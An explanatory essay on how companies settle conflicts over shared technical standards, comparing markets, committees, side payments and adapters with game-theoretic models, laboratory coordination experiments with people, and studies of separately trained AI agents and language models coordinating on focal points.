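A simplified version with the original checkout payoffs of 3 and 2 shows how the two differ. Play continues for as many rounds as needed, and each round of delay reduces the value of the result by 10%.

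1. In each round of the market, each company either commits to its own procedure or waits. If only one commits, the other follows. If both commit, they are stuck with different procedures and get nothing. If both wait, they play another round.
2. In each round of the committee, each company either insists on its own procedure or gives way. If only one gives way, they adopt the other's procedure. If both give way, they toss a coin. If both insist, they meet again.

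Each company chooses at random, as in the mixed equilibrium. Let *V* be a company's expected payoff at the start of a round. In the market, if the other company commits with probability *g*, committing is worth 3(1 − *g*) and waiting is worth 2*g* + 0.9(1 − *g*)*V*. Both must equal *V*, so *g* is about 0.42. In the committee, if the other company gives way with probability *c*, giving way is worth 2(1 − *c*) + 2.5*c* and insisting is worth 3*c* + 0.9(1 − *c*)*V*. Both must again equal *V*, so *c* is about 0.19. The same calculation works for the severe version of the game, with payoffs of 10 and 1.

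| Own procedure, other's procedure | Method | Chance of a match in the end | Average number of rounds | Expected payoff for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2 | Market | 74% | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| 3, 2 | Committee | 100% | 2.9 | 2.09 |
| 10, 1 | Market | 18% | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| 10, 1 | Committee | 100% | 43 | 1.05 |

The committee is slower because two companies that both insist have to try again, but it does better because a clash only delays the match. In the market, the process ends without a match if both companies commit at once. A company in a committee can always get at least 2 straight away by giving way, so it never expects less than 2. A company that waits in the market gets 2 only once the other commits, which may take several rounds, so it expects less than 2. The committee therefore does better however much the companies care about speed. Farrell and Saloner also concluded that the committee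 is more likely to achieve coordination, and that it outperforms the market even after allowing for the value of speed.

When the conflict is severe, however, the committee's advantage nearly disappears. Two companies facing payoffs of 10 and 1 would each expect 5.5 from tossing a coin at the outset but only 1.05 from the committee. Even in the mild case, each company would expect 2.5 from the coin and 2.09 from the committee.

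Letting the market choose favors the company that is ready to launch first. It mostly hurts people who bought into the losing standard or delayed buying until a winner was clear. Choosing by committee favors companies that can afford to send staff and are able to wait. Because attending is expensive, the companies with the strongest private interest in the outcome are the most likely to attend.

Farrell and Saloner found that a committee works better when its members can walk out and commit to their own standards. When both sides keep insisting, one can end the deadlock by going ahead, and the other will usually prefer to follow. The danger is that both go ahead at once. Parties have more reason to avoid that risk when a match matters a great deal and the private benefit is small, which fits Farrell and Saloner's finding that this hybrid of committee and unilateral commitment then more closely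 resembles a pure committee.

Committees also differ from markets in what they produce. *Coordination on Formal vs. de facto Standards* (Belleflamme, 2000) models two players who choose between a mature market standard and a formal standard that is still improving. The outcome depends partly on how good the formal standard eventually becomes. In the checkout example, the procedures never improve, so nothing makes up for the time the companies spend arguing.

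### Consensus as a war of attrition

Delay may be useful if it helps a committee find the better proposal. David and Monroe (1994), in *Standards development strategies under incomplete information*, treated a sponsor's main decision as when to stop researching and trying to persuade the others. Farrell and Simcoe (2009), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, built a model in which how long a sponsor holds out depends on the quality of its proposal.

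Each of two sponsors knows the quality of its own proposal but not its rival's, and each decides how long to hold out. When one concedes, the committee adopts the other's proposal. If that proposal has quality *q*, its sponsor gets *Wq* and the loser gets *Lq*, where *W* is larger than *L*. Farrell and Simcoe measure vested interest by *v* = (*W* − *L*)/*L*, which is 0.5 when *W* is 3 and *L* is 2. They assume the sponsors cannot compromise or pay each other.

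Each sponsor holds out until the loss from waiting another moment equals the expected benefit. That benefit is the probability that its rival will concede in that moment, multiplied by how much more the sponsor gets from winning than from conceding. A better proposal increases what its sponsor gets from winning but not what it gets from conceding, which depends on the rival's proposal. The sponsor with the better proposal therefore holds out longer, the other concedes first, and the committee ends up with the better proposal.

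The length of the wait is proportional to *v*. Suppose that quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the worse proposal has quality *x*, the share of the standard's value that remains when its sponsor concedes is

(1 − *x*²)^*v*.

If *x* is 0.5, delay uses up about 13% of the value when *W* is 3 and *L* is 2, and about 92% when *W* is 10 and *L* is 1. Patience doesn't change this share, because sponsors who mind delay half as much wait twice as long.

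A committee could avoid the delay by tossing a coin immediately, but it would get a proposal of only average quality. Farrell and Simcoe also consider a neutral party who knows nothing about the proposals, lets the sponsors argue for a while, and chooses at random if neither concedes. The table applies their formulas to proposals whose quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Each entry is the expected quality of the chosen standard minus the loss from delay. A committee that could always identify the better proposal at once would score 0.67.

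| *W*, *L* | *v* | Wait for a concession | Immediate coin toss | Neutral tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 2, 1 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 3, 1 | 2 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 10, 1 | 9 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

With these proposals, waiting beats an immediate coin toss when *v* is below about 1.4. The neutral party does best in every row, but only slightly better than waiting in the first row and only slightly better than a coin toss in the last. With a different spread of quality, an immediate toss or an uninterrupted wait can be best.

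The neutral party should step in once the average quality of the remaining proposals falls to (1 + *v*) times the quality of the weakest that could remain. As weak proposals drop out over time, further waiting does less to separate good proposals from very good ones. For *W* = 3 and *L* = 2, the party should step in once every sponsor with a proposal of quality below 0.5 would have conceded. For *W* = 10 and *L* = 1, it should step in almost immediately, when only sponsors with proposals below about 0.05 would have conceded.

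If the coin toss comes at the right moment, sponsors with poor proposals have no reason to hold out for it. A sponsor whose proposal has quality 0.5 would get 3 × 0.5, or 1.5, by winning. Its rival has held out just as long, so the rival's proposal now has an average quality of 0.75, and losing to it would also bring 2 × 0.75, or 1.5. A sponsor with a worse proposal would get more by losing than by winning.

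A government agency could act as the neutral party by setting a deadline and accepting any agreement the industry reaches before then. A large customer could also do this by announcing which standard it will buy, as could uncommitted members of a standards body by voting. An openly random choice is harder to arrange, because members might refuse to adopt the result and companies might submit poor proposals, hoping to win by luck. Companies could agree to choose at random before they know how good their proposals are, but once they know, those with good proposals want to keep waiting.

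In the model, sponsors have a stronger incentive to make unobserved improvements to their proposals if the committee tosses a coin at once than if it leaves the choice to a war of attrition. Such an improvement benefits its sponsor only if the proposal wins. Each sponsor wins half the time under either method, but delay in the war of attrition reduces the value of winning.

The main weakness of the model is its assumption that only quality makes a sponsor willing to wait. Farrell and Simcoe point out that small firms often need a standard more urgently than large ones do, so a committee that waits for someone to concede may favour large firms. A start-up with six months of funding left will concede to a large developer even if the start-up's message format is better.

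Consensus rules affect how easily one party can hold out. *Compatibility Standards and the Market for Telecommunications Services* (Besen and Saloner, 1988) argues that if a standard needs everyone's consent, any participant can refuse until it gets a large share of the benefits. The paper suggests that this may be why standards bodies usually require less than unanimity. The International Organization for Standardization, for example, defines consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" by any important part of the interests concerned. OASIS, a consortium that develops software standards, lets two thirds of its members approve a proposal if no more than a quarter object.

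A committee can also reduce the advantage of winning over losing. *Choosing the Rules for Formal Standardization* (Farrell, 1996) lists changes to patent policy among the ways to cut delay. If a cap on royalties lowered *W* from 3 to 2.5 and left *L* at 2, *v* would fall from 0.5 to 0.25, and a sponsor with a given proposal would hold out for half as long.

### Following a dominant firm

A war of attrition can also end immediately. If everyone expects one sponsor never to concede, its rival does best to concede at once, and the sponsor then has no reason to give way. Farrell and Simcoe suggest that IBM in computing and AT&T in American telecommunications may once have had this position. A dominant firm can therefore produce a standard quickly, with little negotiation.

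A dominant firm will normally choose the standard it prefers. In the asymmetric checkout game, a dominant travel company would choose the convention that gives it 4 and the hotel chain 1, while a dominant hotel chain would choose the one that gives each of them 2. The other party may accept either, since both are better than nothing. But if the first convention gave the travel company 15 and the hotel chain 10, and the second gave them 1 and 11, a dominant hotel chain would choose the second. It would gain 1, and the travel company would lose 14. The dominant firm may also choose badly because it does not know which technology is best.

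Besen and Saloner distinguish a cheerful leader, which wants others to adopt its standard, from a reluctant one, which wants to remain incompatible to keep its customers. Following the leader does not work as a way to choose a standard when the leader is reluctant. Their example is Ashton-Tate, which had a large share of the database software market and resisted attempts to make its dBase language an industry standard.

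A large customer may be a better leader than a seller because its interests are often closer to those of ordinary users. Governments can also impose standards. In their survey, Farrell and Simcoe consider this fairly uncontroversial when the gains from coordination are large and there is little room for innovation and little doubt about the options, as with daylight-saving time. For highly technical standards, officials may lack expertise or come under one firm's influence, and everyone may then have to keep using the standard those officials chose.

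### Side payments and concessions

Suppose the payoffs in the asymmetric checkout game are amounts of money, and the companies can pay each other. The travel company's procedure is worth 5 in total and the hotel chain's is worth 4. If they use the travel company's procedure and the travel company pays the hotel chain 1.5, each ends up with 2.5. Both prefer this to the 2 each would get from the hotel chain's procedure.

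The payment also resolves the conflict between the principles. The total is 5, the highest available, and splitting it equally maximizes both the worst-off party's payoff and the Nash product. The companies may still argue over the amount, since any payment between 1 and 2 leaves both better off than under the hotel chain's procedure.

Payments make companies more likely to choose the procedure that is worth most in total, and they compensate the company that gives up its own. Besen and Saloner point out that they need not be in cash. The winner could license its technology to the losers on good terms. Farrell and Simcoe's model of consensus leaves payments out because standards bodies rarely encourage them. Customers are seldom present when rival firms pay each other to agree on a standard, so the payments may raise antitrust concerns. Companies might also put forward weak proposals just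 to be bought off. Trading favours across several standards avoids cash, but a company that gives way first has to trust the others to return the favour later.

Payment also fails when the people affected have not yet arrived, because developers that will build agents in three years cannot bargain today. Present users could set up a fund to compensate later ones, but each would prefer the others to contribute and would understate how much it stood to lose if the standard were abandoned.

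Concessions in the design are more common. The companies might combine parts of both checkout procedures so that neither company has an advantage, although the result may be clumsier than either original. They might instead standardise the parts they agree on and leave the rest optional, which reduces conflict but also compatibility. A booking still fails if the travel company's agent requires an option that the hotel chain's agent does not support.

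### Adapters

An adapter lets each company keep its own convention, so the companies don't need to agree on a winner beforehand. Each publishes its specification, and whoever benefits from a connection can build and pay for the adapter. Besen and Saloner observe that if translation were free and perfect, standards would be unnecessary. They also consider adapters useful while several technologies compete, because users can connect to each other while they learn which technology is best.

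The drawbacks of adapters grow with use. Translating between conventions often loses some information, and an adapter that is good enough for an occasional booking may be too slow or unreliable for millions of them. The number of adapters can also grow quickly as conventions are added. Two conventions need one two-way adapter, but ten need 45 if every pair has its own. Large users of communications networks told Besen and Saloner that adapters were a poor substitute for a shared standard.

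Adapters can also shift bargaining power. The Nash product multiplies the companies' gains over having no agreement. Suppose the hotel chain builds a one-way adapter that would give it 1 without any agreement and leave the travel company with nothing. The Nash product becomes (2 + 2*q*)(1 − *q*), which is highest when *q* is 0, so the solution changes from the fair coin to the hotel chain's own procedure. The hotel chain would also gain nothing by accepting the travel company's procedure, which gives the chain 1 as well.

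A company may therefore build an adapter to gain bargaining power, and a rival may try to stop it. When Atari developed an adapter that let its users play Nintendo games, Nintendo blocked it by asserting intellectual property rights in an encryption chip inside each new game. A company can also make an adapter unreliable rather than block it, which gives users a reason to switch. Adapters work best when both sides want them, or when neither can stop the other from building one.

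### Why pure coordination needs little of this

In the date game, each company values both matches equally, so it makes no difference to either company whether the match is chosen by the sum, the worst-off rule or the Nash product. The companies therefore need neither a coin toss nor compensation.

Neither side has a reason to hold out when it gets as much from losing as from winning. In Farrell and Simcoe's model of consensus, *v* is then 0 and the delay disappears, even if one company's proposal is better than the other's. Both companies want the better proposal, so each can report how good its own is and the other can believe it.

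When interests differ, talking may do harm. Besen and Saloner describe a model in which companies are unsure whether others will switch to a new standard. If all of them want to switch, talking removes the uncertainty. If they disagree, a company that slightly opposes the change has a reason to exaggerate its opposition, which can prevent a switch that would otherwise have happened. For the date format, the companies need only a single meeting or someone whose choice the others will follow.

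Besen and Saloner warn that when a standard gives nobody a competitive advantage, agreement should be easy, but the temptation to leave the work of setting the standard to others is greatest. A company may benefit too little from a shared date format to send an engineer to a meeting, and if every company decides the same way, there will be no shared format. Besen and Saloner expect this most in industries with many small firms, or where the benefits go mainly to the public. Governments may then have to supply the standard, as they have done for weights and measures.

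## Experiments with people

In laboratory experiments, people who have to choose simultaneously and without talking often don't give up a small private benefit to use a shared focal point. In theory, such a benefit should do little harm to coordination, because players who recognise the same focal point have good reason to give up a few cents and use it, as Schelling expected them to.

### A conflict over ten cents

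In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) first asked subjects to choose between two buildings in Chicago, the world-famous Sears Tower (now the Willis Tower) and the little-known AT&T Building across the street. Subjects imagined that they and a University of Chicago student would each get $100 if they went to the same building and nothing otherwise. Of 60 subjects, 90% chose the Sears Tower, so two subjects drawn at random would match 82% of the time.

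The researchers then added a conflict of $1. Player 1 would get $100 at the Sears Tower and $101 at the AT&T Building, and player 2 would get the reverse. Only 60% of 99 subjects now chose the Sears Tower. Crawford (2008) reports in *Modeling Behavior in Novel Strategic Situations via Level-k Thinking* that the share was 61% for player 1 and 58% for player 2, which implies a match rate of about 52%. With a difference of $10, the shares were 50% and 47%, which implies a match rate of about 50%, the same as tossing coins.

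No money depended on these answers, because the instructions in Crawford and colleagues' *Web Appendix* asked subjects only to imagine the game. In the next set of games, students could win money by choosing the same letter, X or Y, as an anonymous classmate. The researchers expected X to stand out, and it did when the payoffs were equal. The table's last column gives the mixed-equilibrium benchmark.

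| Both choose X (player 1, player 2) | Both choose Y (player 1, player 2) | Player 1 chose X | Player 2 chose X | Expected match rate | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5, $5 | $5, $5 | 76% | 76% | 64% | 50% |
| $5, $5.10 | $5.10, $5 | 78% | 28% | 38% | 50% |
| $5, $6 | $6, $5 | 33% | 61% | 46% | 50% |
| $5, $10 | $10, $5 | 36% | 60% | 47% | 44% |

The smallest conflict reduced expected earnings the most. With ten cents in dispute, the average player could expect to earn $1.90, compared with $3.18 when the payoffs were equal.

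The reason for the mismatches also changed. In the ten-cent game, 78% of player 1s and 72% of player 2s chose the letter the other player preferred, so mismatches occurred mostly because both gave way. When the difference was $1 or $5, most players in both roles insisted on their own favourite. The Sears Tower answers show no such reversal.

### How many steps ahead people think

Crawford and colleagues explained the reversal with a level-k model, in which people differ in how many steps of reasoning they take. A level-0 player acts on instinct. A level-1 player chooses the best response to a level-0 player, and a level-2 player chooses the best response to a level-1 player. Level-0 players may exist only in other players' minds.

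In the model, a level-0 player in the games with a conflict picks its own favourite with a probability *p* slightly above one half. A level-1 player in the role of player 1 prefers Y and expects player 2 to choose X with probability *p*. In the ten-cent game, X is worth 5*p* on average and Y is worth 5.10(1 − *p*), so giving way by choosing X is better if *p* is above 0.505. In the $1 game, Y is worth 6(1 − *p*), so giving way is better only if *p* is above 0.545. If *p* is 0.52, level-1 players give way in the ten-cent game but choose their own favourite in the $1 game. Level-2 players expect this and do the opposite.

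If 70% of players are at level 1 and 30% at level 2, the model predicts that 70% of those playing as player 1 and 30% of those playing as player 2 will choose X in the ten-cent game. The observed shares were 78% and 28%. In the other two conflict games, the model predicts 30% and 70%, and the observed shares were about 35% and 60%. The predictions fit well, but only if *p* lies in a band four percentage points wide, which Crawford and colleagues inferred from the choices they were trying to explain. The model also predicts that everyone will choose X when the payoffs are equal, but 24% chose Y.

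Van Elten and Penczynski (2019), in *Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs*, collected some more direct evidence about how people reason by giving subjects an incentive to explain their thinking to others in their group. When payoffs were symmetric, team reasoning played an important role: players looked for the rule that would serve them both best if both followed it. When payoffs were asymmetric, they more often used level-k reasoning to predict the other player, and they frequently failed to match. However, *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, a survey of level-k research, notes that Crawford and colleagues found some evidence of team reasoning in other versions of their games.

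The ten-cent game illustrates a risk for developers who train agents to defer. If two companies each train their agents to adopt the other's format whenever little is at stake, the agents will fail to match, just as they would if both always insisted on their own format.

### Attempts to restore coordination

Parravano and Poulsen (2015), in *Stake size and the power of focal points in coordination games*, tested whether people take more care when they have more money to lose. As Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020) describe the design in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, some subjects played for a tenth of the usual payoffs and others for three times as much. In symmetric games, larger stakes led more people to choose the salient label. In asymmetric games, the match rate did not vary with the stakes and stayed close to the mixed-equilibrium benchmark. The asymmetric result is not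 very surprising, because tripling every payoff also triples the private benefit, so the probability at which a player should insist remains the same.

A more conspicuous focal point does help, but less when players' interests conflict. Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng (2022), in *Overcoming coordination failure in games with focal points*, showed 210 students a pie with one red slice and between one and ten white ones. Students who chose the same slice as their partner won the amounts written on it. With equal payoffs, the match rate rose from 58% with two slices to 85% with eleven, because the red slice stood out more among many white ones. When the partners had conflicting interests, the rate rose from 50% to 61% with payoffs of £10.10 and £10, and from 49% to 57% with payoffs of £15 and £6.

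In a second experiment, 98 students saw pies of all four sizes. They chose the red slice more often than students who saw only one size. In the two-slice game with payoffs of £15 and £6, for example, 66% chose it, compared with 54% in the first experiment. Rojo Arjona and colleagues think that students learned the rule from the pies where it was obvious and applied it to the others. If companies learn in the same way, a rule they have used to settle easy questions between them may help with harder ones.

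Rojo Arjona and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Penczynski and co-authors that split each payoff to highlight the players' common interest in matching. Coordination improved when the common part was very prominent, but the conflict still reduced it. This suggests that reminding companies how much they would all gain from a shared checkout rule is worth doing but will not settle whose rule it should be.

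Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2017) took the opposite approach and hid the conflict from some players. In *Focal Points and Payoff Information in Tacit Bargaining*, they suspected that laboratory games exaggerate conflict by showing players exactly what the others stand to gain. In their game, two players sat at opposite ends of an on-screen table with two discs on it. Each player claimed discs without seeing the other's claims, and if both claimed the same disc, neither got anything. A disc could be worth £10 to one player and £11 to the other. In some pairs, both players knew all the values, and in others each player knew only their own. Other pairs knew the two possible amounts but not which amount applied to which disc.

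Players who knew only their own values could not tell whether they had a conflict, since both might have done best with the same division. They matched no more often than players who knew they had a conflict, and possibly less often. Each seems to have found it hard to ignore the extra pound, although knowing about it could not help them coordinate. Players who did not know which disc was worth more matched more often, but still less often than players in a pure coordination game. Companies that keep their payoffs secret are like the players who knew only their own values, so secrecy is unlikely to help them.

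A neutral third option can help people coordinate. Isoni and colleagues cite games by Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden in which players choose among three possible matches. In one game the matches paid 10 and 9, 9 and 10, or 9 and 9, and 69% of players chose the third, although it paid neither player more than either of the others. In another game the third match paid 9 and 8, and only 5.6% chose it. The third option was unique in both games, so uniqueness alone cannot explain its success, and equality evidently mattered. Similarly, a checkout procedure that gives neither company an advantage over the other might attract both, even if each slightly prefers its own.

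### Distance, inequality and conflict

Focal points keep more of their effect under conflict when they indicate who should have what. In an earlier version of the disc game, which Isoni and colleagues review, one disc lay closer to each player in some rounds, while in others both discs were equally far from both players. The table gives the share of the available money that pairs could expect to collect.

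| Payoffs from an agreement | Discs equally far from both players | One disc closer to each player |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 47% | 84% |
| 6 and 5 | 49% | 65% |
| 8 and 3 | 46% | 51% |
| 10 and 1 | 35% | 37% |

The rule "take the one nearer to you" raised the share by 38 percentage points when the payoffs were equal, by 16 when they were 6 and 5, and by 2 when they were 10 and 1. Unlike in the X-Y games, a mild conflict weakened the focal point without eliminating it. Perhaps people accept a rule more readily when it resembles ownership. Developers might likewise find it easier to agree that whoever holds a customer's account runs the login step than to agree on one company's procedure for everything.

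Unequal payoffs and conflicting preferences usually occur together, but Isoni, Sugden and Zheng separated them in the "pizza night game". A wife and husband must choose between two pizza places without talking. The wife enjoys pizza more, so she gets the larger payoff at either place, but neither cares which place they go to. Players matched more often in this game than in the battle of the sexes, even when one got 17 and the other 4. They still matched less often than in pure coordination. A hotel chain may therefore resent a date format that saves its partner far more money than it saves the chain, but a dispute over which format to use is the greater obstacle.

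### Talking before choosing

Companies are seldom as isolated as the subjects in these experiments, and even a little communication changes the results. The one-shot games are more like two developers releasing agents without consulting each other than two companies negotiating.

In experiments that Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross published in 1993, one match was worth 600 points to the first player and 200 to the second, and the other match was worth the reverse. Without communication, pairs reached the first player's favourite match in 19% of cases, according to Isoni and colleagues' review. When the first player could send a non-binding message saying what they intended to do, pairs reached it in 96% of cases. Telling both players that the first player chose first, without revealing the choice, raised the figure from 19% to 62%.

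When the players matched this way, the second player got only a third as much as the first. But the second player's expected payoff was at least 192 points with the message, compared with 150 in the mixed equilibrium, so both players benefited when the second one listened. Only one player could speak, so the design avoids the harder problem of competing announcements.

In another disc experiment, both players could communicate in a limited way, because for 90 seconds each could see the other's claims and revise their own. Players rarely left money unclaimed, and they preferred the most equal division that used all of it. The positions of the discs mattered mainly when there were several such divisions, and then they influenced who got the larger share. These results are encouraging for companies that can make proposals and counterproposals, but they also suggest that the companies will argue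 about fairness first and look for a focal point only if fairness doesn't settle the question.

Some ties between players help them coordinate even without talking. In *Bargaining over endowments produced by joint activity* (Xue, Sitzia and Turocy, 2021), pairs who had first worked together on a route-finding task agreed more often in a later bargaining game. Groups may also decide differently from individuals. In an experiment by Sitzia and Zheng, two-person teams followed the focal point more often than individuals did, especially when the payoff differences were small. Both results suggest that companies may coordinate somewhat better than anonymous students, although a two-person team is very different from a company with a legal department.

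None of these games let subjects make a contract, such as an agreement in the $5 and $6 game to choose X and share the $11 equally. The experiments therefore don't show how often companies would reach such a contract or how long they would haggle over it. They also provide little evidence about waiting, because subjects in the X-Y games had to choose without knowing what the other had done.

### Playing again with the same partner

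Hawkins and Goldstone (2016), in *The Formation of Social Conventions in Real-Time Environments*, recruited 284 pairs of people online to play a repeated game. In each round, the two players moved across a screen toward two targets. One target was worth 1 cent, and the other was worth 2 cents for some pairs and 4 cents for others. If both players reached the same target, neither got anything. The more valuable target appeared at the top or the bottom at random. Some pairs had to commit to a target before moving, while others could change course on the way in response to each other.

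Players could use either of two fair conventions. They could take turns at the better target, or one could always go to the top and the other to the bottom, so that chance decided who did better each time. The second convention is a correlated equilibrium, like the shared coin toss.

Pairs who could change course earned 84% of the possible money, while pairs who had to commit in advance earned about 70%. Being able to react also made the results fairer when the better target was worth 4 cents. This supports the idea that waiting and watching can replace some negotiation, because one player could see the other heading for the better target and turn away.

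Whether a lasting convention formed depended on the gap between the payoffs. Hawkins and Goldstone call this gap the stakes. It measures how much the players have to fight over, whereas Parravano and Poulsen varied the stakes by multiplying every payoff by the same factor. Among pairs who could change course, those competing for 4 cents settled into more predictable patterns than those competing for 2 cents. The 4-cent pairs fought harder at first, heading for the same target for longer before one player gave way, but about a third of the way through the game they were fighting less than the 2-cent pairs. Among pairs who had to commit in advance, stability did not differ significantly between the two payoffs.

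Hawkins and Goldstone propose that players can settle a small conflict afresh each time, but that a larger one makes repeated contests worth avoiding with a rule. The 2-cent pairs also earned 84%, so they lost nothing by not having a rule. Agents that can negotiate each transaction easily may likewise not need a fixed convention when little is at stake. The comparison is limited because players could switch targets without penalty, which is not true of switching checkout procedures, and because 50 or 60 rounds for a few cents each are weak evidence about a standard that may last twenty years.

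### Groups with opposed preferences

Many developers deal with several others and need to use the same convention with all of them. Broere, Buskens and colleagues (2019), in *An experimental study of network effects on coordination in asymmetric games*, studied this situation with 240 participants in Madrid and Utrecht. In each session, 20 people played 20 rounds. Each round, they chose blue or yellow and played that colour with everyone they were connected to. Half got 10 points for matching on blue and 8 for matching on yellow, and the other half got the reverse. After each round, they learned how many of their contacts had chosen each colour.

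Each group played on three networks with the same number of people and the same density of connections.

- In the random network, no one had many more contacts than anyone else, and there were no close-knit clusters. Six of the twelve sessions had still not settled after 20 rounds.
- In the clustered network, every session settled, but usually with both colours in use. People agreed with those in their own cluster and differed from those in others, much as neighbouring American railways shared a gauge that stopped at the edge of a region.
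- In the centralised network, a few people had many contacts and most had few. Every session settled, nearly always with almost everyone on the same colour.

A computer model in which players gradually learn from their neighbours' choices had predicted that the best-connected people would determine the result in the centralised network. It predicted the winning colour in ten of the twelve sessions, and in the other two the group settled on the opposite colour. A few developers that deal with everyone may therefore be able to establish a convention quickly, and it will probably be the one they prefer. Broere and colleagues tested only one network of each type, so other networks with a few hubs may behave differently.

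The participants saw only what their own contacts did, whereas companies can often find out what most of the market uses. Broere and colleagues mention another experiment in which people moved around, and information about everyone's choices made it much easier for the whole group to coordinate. They also point out that people who know the majority shares their preference may hold out against their neighbours, hoping that those neighbours will eventually conform.

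## Experiments with AI agents

In 2021, Stastny and colleagues tested what happens when separately trained agents meet. They used reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. These agents were small neural networks that could not talk or read a specification, so the experiment is dated. It is still useful because it compares games with and without a distributive conflict.

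### Agents trained apart

In self-play, agents that trained together play each other. In cross-play, agents from separate training runs meet, as the agents of two developers would.

Two of the four games, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, had a single cooperative outcome. In the Coin Game, a red and a blue player move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains 1 point for each coin it takes, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points, so both do best by leaving each other's coins alone.

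The other two games had several cooperative outcomes that the players ranked differently. One was a repeated version of the asymmetric checkout game, with payoffs of 4 and 1 or 2 and 2. The other was a Coin Game with two new kinds of coin. Players could collect a Cooperation coin only by stepping on it together, and one of them gained more from it. A Disagreement coin went only to the player of its colour. The players earned the most in total by taking only Cooperation coins. For a more equal result, the player who gained less had to take a Disagreement coin occasionally, and the other had to accept this.

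One training method resembled tit-for-tat. Each agent learned one strategy that scored well on a given welfare function and another that punished the other player, and it switched to punishment when it detected cheating. The welfare function was the sum of payoffs for some agents and that sum minus a penalty for inequality for others.

In the games with one cooperative outcome, separately trained agents typically cooperated. In the other two games, they did slightly worse than agents trained together if they shared a welfare function and much worse if they didn't. In the checkout game, they had no way to respond to the disagreement. In the new Coin Game, they sometimes punished each other for following a different fair principle, mistaking it for cheating.

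Another method, LOLA, trains each agent to account for how its partner will learn and uses no explicit welfare function. In the checkout game, some LOLA runs settled on one match and some on the other, and agents from different runs then failed to match when paired. A developer can therefore end up on one side of a normative disagreement without having chosen a principle.

### Norm-adaptive agents

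Stastny and colleagues then built agents that could change principles during play. These agents worked as follows.

1. The developer gives the agent a set of acceptable welfare functions. The agent starts with one of them, either at random or in an order of preference.
2. If the agent detects that the other player is merely following a different welfare function, it draws again from its own set.
3. If the agent detects real cheating, it punishes the other player as before.

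Checking for disagreement first prevents the agent from punishing an honest difference of principle. In the checkout game, agents failed to coordinate only when their sets of welfare functions did not overlap.

The table gives cross-play scores in the new Coin Game. A score of 0 means cooperation failed completely, and 1 means the result was the best possible under at least one of the two welfare functions.

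| First agent follows | Second agent: sum | Second agent: less inequality | Second agent: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sum** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Less inequality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

When the first agent tried to maximize the sum of both players' payoffs and the second preferred less inequality, making either one flexible raised the score from 0.12 to at least 0.69. But two rigid agents scored 0.92 when the principles were swapped. This is probably because a player who gains less from Cooperation coins and tries to maximize the sum never takes a Disagreement coin, so its partner has nothing to punish. Rigid agents do badly when each follows the principle that favours its own side, which is unfortunately the one its developer is most likely to choose.

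### Flexible agents against rigid ones

Flexibility can hurt a developer whose agent meets a rigid one. Suppose the travel company's agent accepts only the sum of payoffs, while the hotel chain's agent accepts either the sum or the worst-off rule and picks one at random each time until the two agents match. On average they lose one booking before they match, and from then on the travel company gets 4 and the hotel chain gets 1.

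Suppose each company can make its agent either flexible or rigid, where a rigid agent accepts only the principle that favours its company. If both are flexible, each principle is equally likely to win. Not counting bookings lost along the way, the average payoffs are as follows.

| Type of agent | Hotel chain: flexible | Hotel chain: rigid |
|---|---|---|
| **Travel company: flexible** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
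| **Travel company: rigid** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Both companies being flexible is not an equilibrium, because the travel company could get 4 instead of 3 by becoming rigid, and the hotel chain could get 2 instead of 1.5. The equilibria are the two cells in which one company is flexible and the other is rigid, and each company prefers the one in which it is rigid. The companies' conflict is now over the design of their agents instead of the choice of procedure.

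Stastny and colleagues also showed that when two companies' agents hold different principles, and each principle produces an equilibrium, neither company can get more by keeping to its own principle than the other's would have given it. If it could, it would gain by departing from the other principle's outcome, so that outcome would not be an equilibrium. In the checkout game the limits are 2 for the travel company and 1 for the hotel chain. A flexible agent reaches its company's limit against a rigid one, but two rigid agents get nothing. Agents that punish any departure forever can get stuck in mutual punishment, since each treats the other's normal behaviour as a departure.

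The designers of these agents listed the possible principles in advance. Stastny and colleagues suggested that future agents might instead discuss which principle to use. Language models can at least hold such a discussion, and researchers have since tested them with and without a conflict of interest.

### Focal points among language models

When two language models have no conflict of interest but cannot communicate, they need the same option to stand out to both in order to coordinate. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each question offered a short list, and two players scored if they chose the same item. The researchers asked each model every question 90 times and shuffled the list to control for order.

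The coordination score is the probability that two randomly drawn answers agree, multiplied by the number of options. Random choice gives a score of about 1, and perfect agreement on one of five options gives 5. Taken together, seven models from Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI scored roughly as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones.

When asked to coordinate on one of Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, most people chose Florida. The models tended to choose whichever option came first, which doesn't help two players coordinate if they see the list in different orders. From a list of years, people favoured 2000, while many models chose 1979 because it was the only prime number. More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B, an OpenAI model, often produced an elaborate argument and still picked the first option.

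Models from the same family did better together. The table gives scores for the task in which players knew they had to coordinate.

| Questions | People | Llama models (Meta) | Qwen models (Alibaba) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

Aharon and colleagues attribute the advantage to the smaller variety of answers within a family. Combining people's answers with those of GPT-oss-120B lowered the score below that of people alone, by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham. Telling the model that it came from the city and that its partner was a person from there reduced these losses to 0.09 and 0.49.

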